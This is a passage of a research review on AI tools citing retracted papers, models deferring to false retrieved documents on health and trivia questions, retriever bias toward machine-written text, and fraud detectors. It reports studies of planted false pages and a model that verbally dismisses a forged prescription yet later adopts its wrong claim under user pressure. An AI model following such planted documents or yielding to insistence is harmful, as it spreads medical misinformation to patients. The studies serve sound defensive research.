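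| MIT Technology Review | Four research tools with search | 21 retracted | 5 to 18 cited, none with a warning | The database, at least for Consensus |
| Tay | Academic tools and deep research modes | 2 retracted | More warnings for the famous paper | The database in some tools, the passing on of the flag in others |
| MSK Library | SciSpace, Consensus, Elicit | 1 retracted | No warning in any summary | An old file at SciSpace, later steps at Elicit |
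| Metze and colleagues, in Retraction Watch | 21 chatbots | 50 retracted, 82 sound | Under half found, with many false accusations | Unclear |
| Thelwall and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, no search | 217 retracted or doubtful | No mention in 6,510 reports | The model |
| Thelwall | Three open models, no search | 161 retracted | 12% to 18% recognised | The model |

When an AI research tool searches for papers, a retraction warning can be missing from the database, get lost before it reaches the model, or reach the model but not appear in the answer. The best evidence for a database fault comes from Consensus, which cited far fewer retracted papers after it added new retraction data. SciSpace's copy of the tamoxifen paper, which had no retraction stamp, is another example of this fault.

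Tay confirmed that scite's ordinary search page marked the famous paper as retracted, but the scite assistant summarised the paper without mentioning the retraction. Primo did the same. Better retraction data would not have helped, because scite already had the flag. Outsiders cannot tell whether the software failed to pass the flag to the model or the model left it out of the answer.

The stamped PDFs come closest to showing a fault in the model itself. The chatbots could report the retraction when asked about it, so the stamp must have been readable. Either the model or its developers' instructions caused the summaries to leave it out.

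Two accidents in Thelwall's studies suggest that models use a retraction warning when it is prominent enough. In the 2025 study, two papers had a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and GPT-4o mini gave them 1.01 and 1.13 stars, close to the bottom of the scale. In the 2026 study, three of the supposedly sound papers had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When given the full text, the models recognised this in eight of nine answers. Five papers is a very small sample, and the 2026 prompt asked directly about retraction, but both results are consistent with Undermind's success with a marked title. Experiments that control which documents the model receives can separate the model's contribution from the database's much more clearly than these audits can.

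### From targeted tests to ordinary use

All these audits aimed their questions at retracted papers, so their failure rates are much higher than an ordinary user would meet. Chauhan proposes a score that would apply to any set of answers:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

If an answer has no supporting citations, the denominator is 1. An answer with ten supporting citations, one of them retracted and unflagged, scores 0.9. A paper cited as an example of a retraction does not lower the tool's score.

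Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from PubMed or Semantic Scholar would often score about 0.998 without taking any precautions, because retracted papers are rare. On everyday questions, the score would therefore hardly distinguish tools that take precautions from tools that don't. It would be more informative on questions like Gu's, which are designed to lead to retracted papers. The score also doesn't penalize two problems the audits found. DeepSeek would score well by inventing references, because no journal could have retracted them, and Metze's chatbots would lose no points for false accusations.

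The most recent evidence is anecdotal. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (October 2026) describe two conversations in which they asked ChatGPT specifically for trustworthy research. For a question about soy labels and taste, ChatGPT described a study by the food researcher Brian Wansink as peer-reviewed and "the most directly relevant", though the journal had retracted it in April 2017. For a question about TIGIT, a protein that regulates immune responses, it recommended a 2015 paper in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* as the one authoritative citation to use, though the journal had retracted it in July 2024 because of falsified data.

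McIntosh and Agrawal do not name the model version or report how many other questions they tried, so the two cases give no failure rate. The cases do show that the problem still occurred in late 2026. The Wansink retraction was more than nine years old by then, so a training cutoff or a slow index is unlikely to explain the failure.

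## Why does a false document change the answer, and by how much?

A single false document can reverse most of a model's correct answers. In experiments by Amirshahi and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed with the medical consensus on 82% of general health questions without any documents, but on only 3% when given one page invented to mislead. False pages from ordinary websites reduced agreement less, as did false pages about COVID-19. Including accurate pages alongside the false ones restored much of the agreement if there were enough of them.

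A false document changes the answer only if the retriever selects it and the model follows it rather than what it learned in training.

### Do retrievers favour machine-written text?

A fabricated paper can match a question as closely as a genuine one, and if a language model wrote it, it may have a slight further advantage. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that pair human-written passages with machine-written versions of the same content. They scored the top five results of each search by

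Δ = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / log₂(1 + i)

where sᵢ is 1 if a person wrote the passage at rank i and −1 if a machine did. The weights wᵢ make higher ranks count for more. A score of 0 means no preference, and a negative score means that machine-written text ranked higher.

Five of the retrievers were trained on questions paired with passages that annotators had marked as relevant. Their scores were negative, indicating a preference for machine-written passages, in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection, and 61 of those results were statistically significant. Machine-written passages made up 57% to 67% of the weighted top five on a collection of COVID-19 research, against 50% for an even split, but only 51% to 54% on two other biomedical and scientific collections.

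General-purpose retrievers gave mixed results overall. On those same three collections, however, they significantly favoured machine-written text in 6 of 15 combinations and human-written text in none.

Huang and colleagues attribute retrievers' preference for machine-written text to their training data. Passages that annotators mark as relevant tend to be easier for a language model to predict, word by word, than the rest of the collection, and machine-written text is also easier to predict. A retriever that learns to treat predictable prose as a sign of relevance will therefore favour machine-written passages too. When the researchers trained three retrievers on relevance labels for the first time, all three shifted towards machine-written text. But across 57.6 million question-passage pairs, the correlation between predictability and retrieval score was only about −0.02 to −0.03, so predictability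 can explain only a small part of any ranking.

The machine-written versions kept the meaning of the originals, so the advantage does not depend on the text being false. An honest author who polishes an abstract with a chatbot would gain as much as a paper mill that generates one.

### When the document contradicts the model's memory

Current models usually follow a document that contradicts what they know. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 trivia questions, such as who directed a certain film, and put one short sentence giving a wrong answer before each question. GPT-5.5 repeated the wrong answer 98% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99%.

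Missing knowledge explains part of a false document's effect, but not most of it. GPT-5.5 could answer only 62% of the questions without help. But even when the prompt included the model's own earlier answer, it switched to the wrong one on 98% of the questions it had answered correctly.

Models change an answer they have already given less often when the fact is well known. In another version of the test, the model first answered the question in a conversation and then received the contradicting sentence as a "new source". GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 95% of the questions about obscure subjects and 71% of those about famous ones, with fame measured by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Claude's figures were almost the same.

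The instructions made the biggest difference. When instructed to use only the document, all five models followed it almost every time. When the models were instructed to rely on their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Claude 8%, and DeepSeek V3 71%. The stronger models can evidently resist a false document, but RAG systems usually give the opposite instruction because their purpose is to answer from the documents.

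One researcher ran that study, using single sentences about subjects such as film directors. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) used full passages in the style of news reports and 3,629 questions about real events, half from before the models' training data ended and half from after. The standard prompt warned that the passage might be wrong and told the model to give the answer it believed correct, but GPT-5.1 still gave the planted false answer to 43% of the questions about earlier events and 92% of those about later ones.

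Without the passage, the models could answer at most 10% of the questions about later events, so they had almost no information that could contradict it. A model likewise has almost no information that could contradict a fabricated study of a little-researched gene or tumour.

Asking the model to check the passage can make its answers less accurate. Lai and Huang also tried a prompt with instructions to verify that the passage was sufficient, consistent and trustworthy, and then to base the answer mainly on it. On the earlier events, this raised GPT-5.1's rate of false answers from 43% to 75%. It also cut the rate of correct answers when the passage was true from 92% to 63%, mostly because the model declined to answer. A well-written false passage is relevant and consistent, so it passes such a check, and the prompt then gives it priority over the model's memory.

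Under the checking prompt, the false passage led GPT-5.1 to give wrong answers to 552 questions that it had answered correctly under the standard prompt. A different prompt, which warned of misleading passages and told the model to give its own knowledge priority, restored 546 of those correct answers. It helped much less with questions about recent events, because a warning cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the rate of false answers on these questions fell only from 82% to 75%.

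Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and graded the answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of its grades in a sample of 200, but no person decided which model was right when they disagreed. Errors in about 8% of the grades would be far too few to explain the gap between 43% and 92%.

### Why deferring to documents usually pays

Following the document is often the better bet. Suppose that a question has a yes-or-no answer, that the model's memory is right with probability m, that the document is right with probability d, and that their errors are independent. If the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the document is

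d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + m(1 − d)]

If m = 0.82, GPT-5's score on the health questions, and 2% of documents are false (d = 0.98), the document is right in 91% of disagreements. If 22% are false, it is right in only 44%. The document and the model are equally likely to be right when d equals m, so deferring to the document improves accuracy as long as documents are wrong less often than the model.

A model has no good way to estimate d from a passage, because a fabricated abstract can look just like a sound one. On an obscure question, its memory may be no better than a guess. At m = 0.5 the formula reduces to d, so following the document makes sense even if a fifth of documents are false. A model that always followed the document would be right more often than one that guessed, but it would repeat every false document it received.

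### Does medical language make a false claim more convincing?

The largest study of style, by Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes the test material as real hospital discharge notes with one fabricated recommendation inserted, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical cases written by physicians. One altered note told patients bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to soothe it with cold milk. Several models accepted this, although such patients may need emergency care.

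The models accepted the false claim in 31.7% of 158,000 plainly worded prompts, according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. The figure was 46.1% for the hospital notes and 8.9% for the social media myths. OpenAI's GPT models accepted false claims least often, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, accepted them most often, at 63.6%. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* notes that larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions.

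Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% is weak support for this, because the notes and the Reddit posts contained different claims. Many people have publicly debunked the popular myths in the Reddit posts, so a model's training data probably includes corrections of them. It is much less likely to include a correction of a recommendation that somebody made up for one discharge note. Familiarity could therefore produce a gap like this even if style had no effect. Putting the same false claim into a hospital note and a Reddit post would separate the two explanations.

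The study's other comparison is fairer because it kept the claims the same and varied how the prompt argued for them. An appeal to popularity cut acceptance to 11.9%. But the models were more likely to agree when the user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed the recommendation, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Professional authority therefore seems to have some effect by itself. A fabricated paper has the authority of a journal and the language of a clinical report, but this test measured the effect of a user's claim to expertise, not of a document's style.

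### Do models weigh the source?

Open models give some weight to the source of a claim, but repetition can easily override it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on invented people, buildings and organisations, which the models could not have learned about in training. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth. The researchers labelled the tables with invented sources and measured how much the labels changed the probability of each answer.

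All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Eleven of them ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users.

The researchers then showed the social media table twice and the government table once. All the models favoured the social media version, even when both copies came from the same user. When a single table listed two social media users as its sources, the models still favoured the government version. The models were therefore responding to the repeated text, although a second independent source would be a better reason to change an answer. Instructions to assess credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking.

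Repetition is common in RAG. A system such as OpenScholar splits a full paper into many passages and can give the model several of them at once. Papers written from the same paper-mill template may also make nearly the same claim in nearly the same words. If larger models behave the same way, one fraudulent paper could influence the answer as if it were several sources.

Preferring institutional sources would do little to protect a model against such a paper, because a real journal published it. Schuster and colleagues did not include journals among their sources. They also made the models choose an answer without reasoning first, so models that reason through a conflict may do better.

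Asking a model to judge the documents first may not help much either. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a small experiment in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b assessed how trustworthy the retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

A model can also dismiss a document in words and still adopt its claim. Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, showed medical scans to four small open models and asked yes-or-no questions about them. When a model answered correctly, a scripted user disagreed for up to ten turns and, in half of the conversations, attached a fabricated prescription that supported the wrong answer. In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the prescription and kept its correct answer, but in 40% of those it later switched to the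 wrong one. Of the two models that often dismissed the prescription this way, one later switched in 11% of cases and the other in 77%. The user's insistence must have contributed, so these rates are probably too high for RAG, where nobody argues with the model. They still show that a model's stated doubt about a source is poor evidence that it has disregarded the source.

### Health questions with one document

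The experiment by Amirshahi and colleagues is the most useful of these for medical RAG because it combined real medical questions with real pages containing false information. They used two collections from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. One covers COVID-19, including whether a pneumococcal vaccine prevents the disease, and the other covers general health questions, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy.

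The researchers kept the 27 general questions and 22 COVID-19 questions for which human assessors had identified both an accurate and a false web page. They used up to ten pages of each kind per question. They then added six sets of machine-written false pages that another team had made to test search engines. Some were rewordings of existing false pages, some were accurate pages with the facts reversed, and others were invented to support the wrong answer.

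Six models each answered every question with no document and then with one page at a time. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each answer's position matched the medical consensus, and a second model mostly agreed with its judgments (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.82 and 0.90 on the two collections). The table gives the share of answers that matched the consensus for the neutrally worded general health questions.

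| Model | No document | Accurate page | False web page | Reworded false page | Invented false page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 55.9% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 60.7% | 4.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 57.7% | 1.3% |
| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 52.4% | 2.2% |
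| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 55.0% | 0.4% |

An accurate page improved every model's answers, and the weaker models gained most. This gain comes from the same deference to documents that made the false pages harmful, so a model that ignored documents would have shown neither effect.

GPT-5 had a net loss of nearly half its correct answers when given a false web page, and it lost almost all of them when given an invented page. Stronger models had little advantage when given a false web page. GPT-4.1's lead over DeepSeek's model shrank from 26 percentage points without documents to 4 points with a false web page.

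The percentages are less certain than their confidence intervals suggest. GPT-5's 43.4% has an interval of 36% to 51%, calculated as if each of the 175 false web pages were a separate observation. But those pages concern only 27 questions, and pages on the same question probably succeed or fail together. The true uncertainty can't explain a fall from 82% to 3%, but it could easily explain the differences between models in the same column.

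### Why invented pages did the most damage

Amirshahi and colleagues think that pages written from scratch are more fluent and cover the topic more broadly, whereas reworded pages inherit the awkwardness of the originals. Their own results don't fit the fluency explanation very well. If polished machine prose persuaded models, rewording a false web page should have made it more harmful, but the reworded pages were less harmful than the originals in all six models, by 13 to 24 percentage points. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two sets did not match page for page and the rewording may have softened some claims.

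A simpler explanation is that the invented pages were more direct. Each argued for the wrong answer to the exact question the model then received, while a typical web page covers several things, may hedge, and may mention the false claim only in passing. The results for pages with reversed facts fit this explanation. Those pages were nearly as explicit as the invented ones, and they did more harm than the reworded pages in every model, with GPT-5 at 37%. If directness is the cause, the abstract of a fabricated paper is a dangerous kind of text because it ends by stating the result plainly.

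### Why COVID-19 questions held up better

With a false web page, GPT-5 still agreed with the consensus on 80% of the COVID-19 answers and 43% of the general health answers. With an invented page, it agreed on 31% of the COVID-19 answers and 3% of the general health answers. The other five models scored 58% to 70% with a false web page and 15% to 23% with an invented one.

GPT-5 scored only slightly higher on the COVID-19 questions without documents (86% against 82%), so the difference is in how often false documents changed its answers. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models especially hard to resist misinformation about the pandemic. The training data presumably also contained far more about COVID-19 treatments than about duct tape for warts, a subject in the general collection. Either explanation agrees with the studies of trivia and news, where false documents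 changed models' answers less often on familiar facts than on obscure ones.

The source of the web pages might explain part of the gap, but not all of it. The COVID-19 pages came from news sites and the general ones from the wider web. The invented pages came from neither, and they still showed a gap of 12 to 29 points in the same direction.

Most questions that lead to a paper-mill article are more like the general health questions than the COVID-19 ones, because few developers will have trained a model to resist false claims about a topic as narrow as one RNA molecule in gastric cancer.

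### Adding accurate documents

Amirshahi and colleagues also tested mixtures of documents, but only with GPT-4.1, starting with pairs of one accurate and one false page. On general health questions that leaned towards the right answer, GPT-4.1 agreed with the consensus in 1.7% of cases when it had only an invented page. Adding an accurate page raised this to 39% if the accurate page came first and 45% if it came second.

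One accurate page therefore recovered a large part of the loss, but GPT-4.1 still scored far below the 92.5% it reached on questions worded this way with no documents. In most cases, the model did not fall back on what it had learned in training when the two pages contradicted each other.

The researchers conclude that order hardly matters, because the confidence intervals mostly overlap. In the three comparisons for which they give figures, though, the accurate page did better each time when it came second, by 6 to 8 points. That may be a small real effect, but it is minor compared with the effect of including the accurate page at all.

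Next they tested groups of ten passages with a fixed majority:

- With eight accurate passages first and two false ones after them, GPT-4.1 matched the consensus on every general health question in neutral wording, whichever kind of false page supplied the two passages.
- With eight invented false passages first and two accurate ones after them, it matched on 4% of the general questions, even when the wording leaned towards the right answer. On COVID-19 questions it managed 25%.

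Two passages in ten had almost no effect on the answer when the other eight contradicted them, whether the two were accurate or false. The majority also always came first, so the test can't separate the effect of numbers from the effect of position. Order had only a weak effect in the pairs, which suggests that numbers accounted for most of the effect here.

In the last test, a ranking model chose the ten passages from the whole collection. Machine-written false passages made up 94% of those chosen for general health questions and 92% for COVID-19 questions. When the questions were worded neutrally, GPT-4.1 then agreed with the consensus on 13% of the general health questions and 25% of the COVID-19 ones. The percentages in these ten-passage tests are consistent with totals of 23 general health questions and 16 COVID-19 questions, so a single question changes the result by about 4 points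 for general health and 6 for COVID-19.

This result is much less alarming than it looks, because the collection was very different from PubMed. It held six machine-written false pages for every accurate one, and these false pages made up 77% of the general health pages and 79% of the COVID-19 pages before any ranking. The ranking model raised both shares, to 94% in general health. Part of that rise could come from a preference for machine-written text like the one Huang and colleagues measured. But the false pages also came from research on how to outrank accurate pages, which gave them an advantage that ordinary fraudulent papers lack.

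### How the question is worded

Patients often include an assumption in their question, and this can mislead a model even without a false document. Amirshahi and colleagues wrote each question in three ways. For a treatment that does not work, the user in the neutral version asked whether it works. In the version that leaned towards the right answer, the user mentioned hearing that it works but not believing it. In the version that leaned towards the wrong answer, the user attributed the claim to their doctor and asked how the treatment works.

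Without documents, GPT-5 agreed with the consensus on 85% of general health questions whose wording favoured the correct answer, 82% of neutral questions and 67% of questions whose wording favoured the wrong answer. An accurate page removed the effect of the wording, and GPT-5 was correct on 99% of questions even when the wording favoured the wrong answer. With a false web page, the effect remained, and agreement fell to 47%, 43% and 37% respectively. When GPT-4.1 had the ten passages that the ranking model chose, it scored 17% on general health questions with favourable wording and 4% with unfavourable wording.

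The researchers say this order holds across models and datasets, but their tables contain exceptions. With an accurate page on COVID-19, GPT-5 did worst on the questions that leaned toward the correct answer (86%, compared with 95% on the neutral ones). Wording also has a much smaller effect than the document. With a false web page, changing the wording changed GPT-5's score by about 11 points, while replacing that page with an accurate one changed it by 50 to 62.

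### From the experiments to a real database

A real database rarely holds more false pages than accurate ones. If 2% of passages are false, a set of ten will seldom include more than one, and GPT-4.1 scored 100% on a harder case than that. Scancar and colleagues' classifier flagged 22% of gastric cancer papers. Even if that share of passages were false, six or more of ten would be false only about 1% of the time, assuming each passage is drawn independently.

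But many retrieved passages have no bearing on the answer. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study judged only about three or four of the 16 passages per question relevant. Suppose that three passages decide the answer and that each has a 22% chance of being false. The chance that at least two of them are false is then

3 × 0.22² × 0.78 + 0.22³ = 12%

which is about twelve times the figure for a majority of ten. If papers from the same mill cluster together, the risk is higher still. And if a fabricated paper is the only study of its question, as in a data void, the results for a single document apply directly.

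The size of the effect is harder to generalize to fraudulent papers, because the experiment used yes-or-no questions and false pages about treatments, written for the public. A fraudulent paper usually reports one laboratory or clinical result and is not written to answer a particular person's question. Its purpose is therefore closer to that of the false web pages, although it resembles the invented pages in being fluent, specific and confidently worded. When the model knows little about a question, the loss of accuracy could therefore be closer to that caused by an invented page. In a long answer to an open question, the false paper might instead add one wrong sentence to several correct ones, an error that would be missed by measuring only the answer's overall position.

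Newer models still seem to defer to false documents. GPT-5 handled false pages on COVID-19 better than GPT-4.1 did, but the two did about equally badly with invented pages on general health. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 followed most false passages on unfamiliar subjects in the 2026 tests by Lai and Huang and by Jeripity Venkata. Those tests used news and trivia, so they support the general pattern but don't replicate the medical experiment. The clearest improvement is that some recent models can ignore a document when instructed to, which helps only if they can answer correctly without it.

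In all of these experiments, the model had to answer from the text it was given. A chatbot that can search could look for other studies of the same question or check whether a journal has retracted the paper. These checks could protect it on questions that many studies address, but if the only paper on a question is fabricated, a further search would mostly return that same paper.

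## Can fraudulent papers be found before they are retracted?

Some fraudulent papers can be found before they are retracted, but the detectors in published tests would either miss most of them or wrongly flag many sound papers. The detectors check a paper's wording, references, images or numbers for traces that fabrication tends to leave. A flag usually justifies having a person examine the paper, but rarely justifies deleting it from a retrieval database.

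### How often is a flag right?

The precision of a detector, the share of its flags that are right, depends heavily on how common bad papers are. With p for the share of bad papers, s for the sensitivity and a for the false-positive rate,

precision = s·p / [s·p + a·(1 − p)]

If 10% of 100,000 papers are bad, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 9,000 of the 10,000 bad papers and 4,500 of the 90,000 sound ones, so 67% of the papers it flags are bad. The table shows how this share falls when bad papers are rarer.

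| Share of bad papers | Bad papers flagged, per 100,000 papers | Sound papers flagged, per 100,000 papers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 5.8% | 5,220 | 4,710 | 53% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 0.041% | 37 | 4,998 | 0.7% |

The lowest share is the proportion of biomedical papers that journals retracted during a 33-month test by Mohasel Arjomandi. Estimates of fraud in biomedicine are much higher, so the other rows are closer to what a curator looking for fraud would face. Mistakes are common in those rows too. If 2% of papers are fraudulent, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.8% for nine in ten of its flags to be right.

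Researchers often test detectors on collections in which a quarter or half of the papers are fraudulent. A detector scores much better on these tests than it could on PubMed.

### Wording

Fraudulent papers read slightly differently from sound ones, but the difference is too small to identify individual papers. *Retractions Revisited* (Markowitz, 2026) compared 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 others, each matched by journal and year and nearly always by topic. Two language models were used to identify the fraud cases from 16,663 retraction notices, and a third to resolve the 297 disagreements.

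Markowitz tested the idea, taken from research on company reports, that people with something to hide write obscurely. His index of obscurity rises with jargon, abstract wording and causal words such as "because", and falls with positive words and easy sentences. The fraudulent papers scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on average than the sound ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen fraudulent paper would score above a randomly chosen sound one only about 58% of the time.

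Four of the five components differed as predicted. The fifth, readability, showed the largest difference, but in the opposite direction from the prediction, as the fraudulent papers were easier to read. Markowitz suggests that the formulaic prose of paper mills may be the reason.

The fraudulent papers also contained fewer adjectives, which statistically accounted for 86% of the difference in obscurity. He thinks people describing work they never did have fewer details to give. But part of this link may come from how he measured obscurity. For instance, he lists "more" as an adjective, and it is also one of the quantity words whose absence makes a text count as abstract.

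A model that used more than 100 word categories caught 75% of the fraudulent papers and cleared 68% of the sound ones. If 10% of the literature were fraudulent, only 21% of the papers it flagged would be fraudulent, and if 2% were, only 5% would be. The best model, which used about 9,100 individual words and two-word phrases, caught 77% and cleared 74%. Markowitz considers such models "likely ineffective" for catching new cases. He also did not match each fraudulent paper with a sound one from the same country, so the models may partly have learned to recognise where the authors work.

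### Reputation

Information about the authors and the journal improves detection, but it also biases the detector against people and journals with little prestige. In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) trained a small version of Meta's Llama model to predict whether a journal had retracted a paper. The model received the paper's title and abstract, along with details such as the authors' citation records, their institutions' average citations and the journal's rank. It also gives reasons for its predictions, because its training examples included explanations written by a larger model.

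Its average F1 score on five test sets was 76.2 out of 100. F1 combines precision P and sensitivity R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Journals had retracted between 22% and 39% of the papers in those sets, so a detector that flagged every paper would score about 47. If Pub-Guard-LLM's precision and sensitivity were roughly equal, it must have flagged about 11% of the papers that journals had not retracted. At that rate, only about one in 160 flagged papers would be a retracted one in biomedicine as a whole, where journals have retracted about 0.09% of papers.

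A Llama model without the special training scored 37, which is worse than flagging every article. Chen and colleagues explain that such models tend to classify every article as sound, which Thelwall also found in his tests of famous retractions.

Without the reputation data, the trained detector's score fell to 66.5. To check whether the data that added those ten points also introduced bias, Chen and colleagues compared the detector's verdicts on papers with similar abstracts but different reputations. For 46% of the 2,192 papers, they found signs of bias linked to a low-ranked journal. They then had one version of the model argue for each paper, another argue against it, and a third decide. This cut the total number of signs of bias by 30% and lowered F1 only to 73.5, but signs of bias linked to little-known authors and institutions increased. The researchers state that nobody should use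 the system to reject manuscripts automatically.

### Tortured phrases

Some traces are so odd that finding one in a paper is strong evidence that something is wrong with it. One such trace is a tortured phrase, a nonsensical paraphrase of an established term. *Flagging suspect publications and crowdsourcing post-publication reassessments* gives the example of "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". The usual cause is probably software that replaces words with synonyms to disguise copied text.

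The Problematic Paper Screener, a public website run by the French computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, searches for these phrases. Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues report in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector* that it covers about 130 million articles and lists more than 7,000 suspect expressions. By early 2025 it had found nearly 19,000 papers with at least five tortured phrases each, according to The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener*. That is about one article in 7,000, far below any estimate of the fraud rate, so most fraudulent papers evidently contain few such phrases or none.

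The search also makes mistakes. Clausse and colleagues compared it with a new program that reads the text of each article directly. In the first 200 results they checked, both methods had correctly found a listed phrase in 100 articles. Another 48 were false positives caused by faults in indexing and searching. In the other 52, the new program had missed a phrase, partly because it skips figures, tables and references. The study checked whether the phrases were present, not whether the papers were fraudulent.

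Publishers including Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley use the Problematic Paper Screener, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The screener's team invites publishers to check incoming manuscripts against its public list of tortured phrases (*Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature*). A paper mill can run the same check before submitting, or have a chatbot write fluent text without tortured phrases.

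### Citations of retracted papers

The website also has a detector called Feet of Clay, which lists articles that cite retracted work. The Conversation reported more than 764,000 such articles, including about 5,000 that cited at least five retracted papers. Problematic Paper Screener's *'Feet of Clay' Detector* warns that the listed articles "may be unreliable" and asks readers to report true and false positives.

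Studies of past retractions support the idea that citations to retracted papers can help identify fraudulent papers early. Lou, Zhou and Li, cited by Mohasel Arjomandi, found that journals had retracted 1.43% of the articles that cite retracted papers, 12 times the global rate. But journals often retract papers in batches, and papers in one journal tend to cite one another. Journals may therefore have retracted many of these articles together with the papers they cite, in which case the citations gave no advance warning.

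Mohasel Arjomandi avoided this problem by testing whether citations predict future retractions. He scored each paper using the citations and retractions known on 31 January 2024, froze the scores, and then compared them with the retractions that followed up to 30 October 2026. He had written down the method and the decision rule in advance but did not register them with an outside body.

Of the 10.5 million biomedical papers he tracked, 2.1% cited at least one retracted paper.

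| Retracted papers cited | Papers | Retracted later | Rate | Rate without reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,277,289 | 3,640 | 0.035% | 0.036% |
| 1 | 187,735 | 502 | 0.27% | 0.35% |
| 2 | 23,200 | 119 | 0.51% | 0.79% |
| 3 or 4 | 6,175 | 51 | 0.83% | 1.52% |
| 5 or more | 1,451 | 11 | 0.76% | 2.27% |

The rate stops rising at the bottom of the table because 70% of the papers that cite five or more retracted works are reviews, which journals hardly ever retract. Mohasel Arjomandi separated out the reviews only after seeing the results, so the last column is more tentative than the others.

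Overall, journals retracted papers that cited retracted work 8.8 times as often as other papers. To find out how much of this came from the journals themselves, he compared papers only with others from the same journal and year, and combined the comparisons into one odds ratio:

OR = Σ (AᵢDᵢ / nᵢ) / Σ (BᵢCᵢ / nᵢ)

For each journal and year i, nᵢ is the number of papers. Of the papers that cited retracted work, the journal later retracted Aᵢ and kept Bᵢ. Of the rest, it retracted Cᵢ and kept Dᵢ. A result of 1 would mean no link between citing retracted work and later being retracted.

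The result was 2.99 (95% interval 2.73 to 3.27). Comparing only papers with reference lists of similar length left it almost unchanged, at 3.03. The journal therefore explains much of the raw association, but a threefold difference remains. Being cited by a retracted paper was at least as informative, with an odds ratio of 3.76.

However, citing retracted work is a weak signal for finding papers that will later be retracted, because the risk is small even when tripled. Of the 1,000 papers that cited the most retracted work, journals later retracted nine (0.9%), or 22 (2.2%) when reviews were left out. A curator who flagged every paper with at least one retracted reference would have caught 683 of the 4,323 later retractions and missed the other 84%. Only 0.3% of the flagged papers would have later been retracted.

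The journal's own retraction record did even worse with a starting date of January 2024, with only one later retraction among its 1,000 top-ranked papers. But when Mohasel Arjomandi moved the starting date back to 30 September 2023, during a wave of mass retractions, there were 68, compared with 11 for the citation score. A journal's record is useful during such a wave, but a curator can rarely know in advance when the wave will end.

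### Later retraction as a stand-in for fraud

None of these figures is the share of flagged papers that are fraudulent. Suppose that 5% of papers are fraudulent and a perfect detector flags exactly those. Journals retracted only 0.041% of papers during the test, so at most 0.8% of the detector's flags would have counted as correct. The nine retractions in 1,000 therefore do not show that the other 991 papers are sound. Many probably are sound, since reviewers and critics have good reasons to cite retracted work, and some authors cited a paper before its retraction.

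The test period was also only 2.75 years, about the median delay before a recent biomedical retraction. Some of the retractions, however, were for honest errors, and the database lists a paper mill as a reason for only 418 of the 4,323. Mohasel Arjomandi concludes that a citation flag is "a reason to look".

Pub-Guard-LLM has the same limitation because Chen and colleagues trained it on retractions of every kind. It learned to identify papers that journals retract, including those with honest mistakes, and to treat undetected fraudulent papers as sound.

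### Images

A manipulated image can expose a paper whose text looks normal. In *THEMIS*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 general-purpose AI models about 4,000 questions on images from scientific papers. The researchers made most of the forgeries themselves by pasting parts of one image into another, copying objects within an image, generating images with AI, and reusing images after rotating, flipping or rescaling them. Another 152 questions came from real cases in 41 papers, most of them retracted.

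GPT-5 did best overall, with 56% on an index that lowers a model's average if its results vary widely between tasks. It scored 73% on objects copied within an image but only 44% on AI-generated images. It correctly classified 44% of the real cases of pasting and copying, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, correctly classified 50%.

Reused images are probably the most useful clue to paper mills, which sell many papers and can save work by reusing pictures. GPT-5's score on reused images fell from 38% when researchers had made one edit to 17% when they had made three. The model had to name the exact edits to score, so these figures probably understate how often it noticed the reuse. Even so, a forger can make reuse harder to detect by flipping, enlarging and recolouring a picture.

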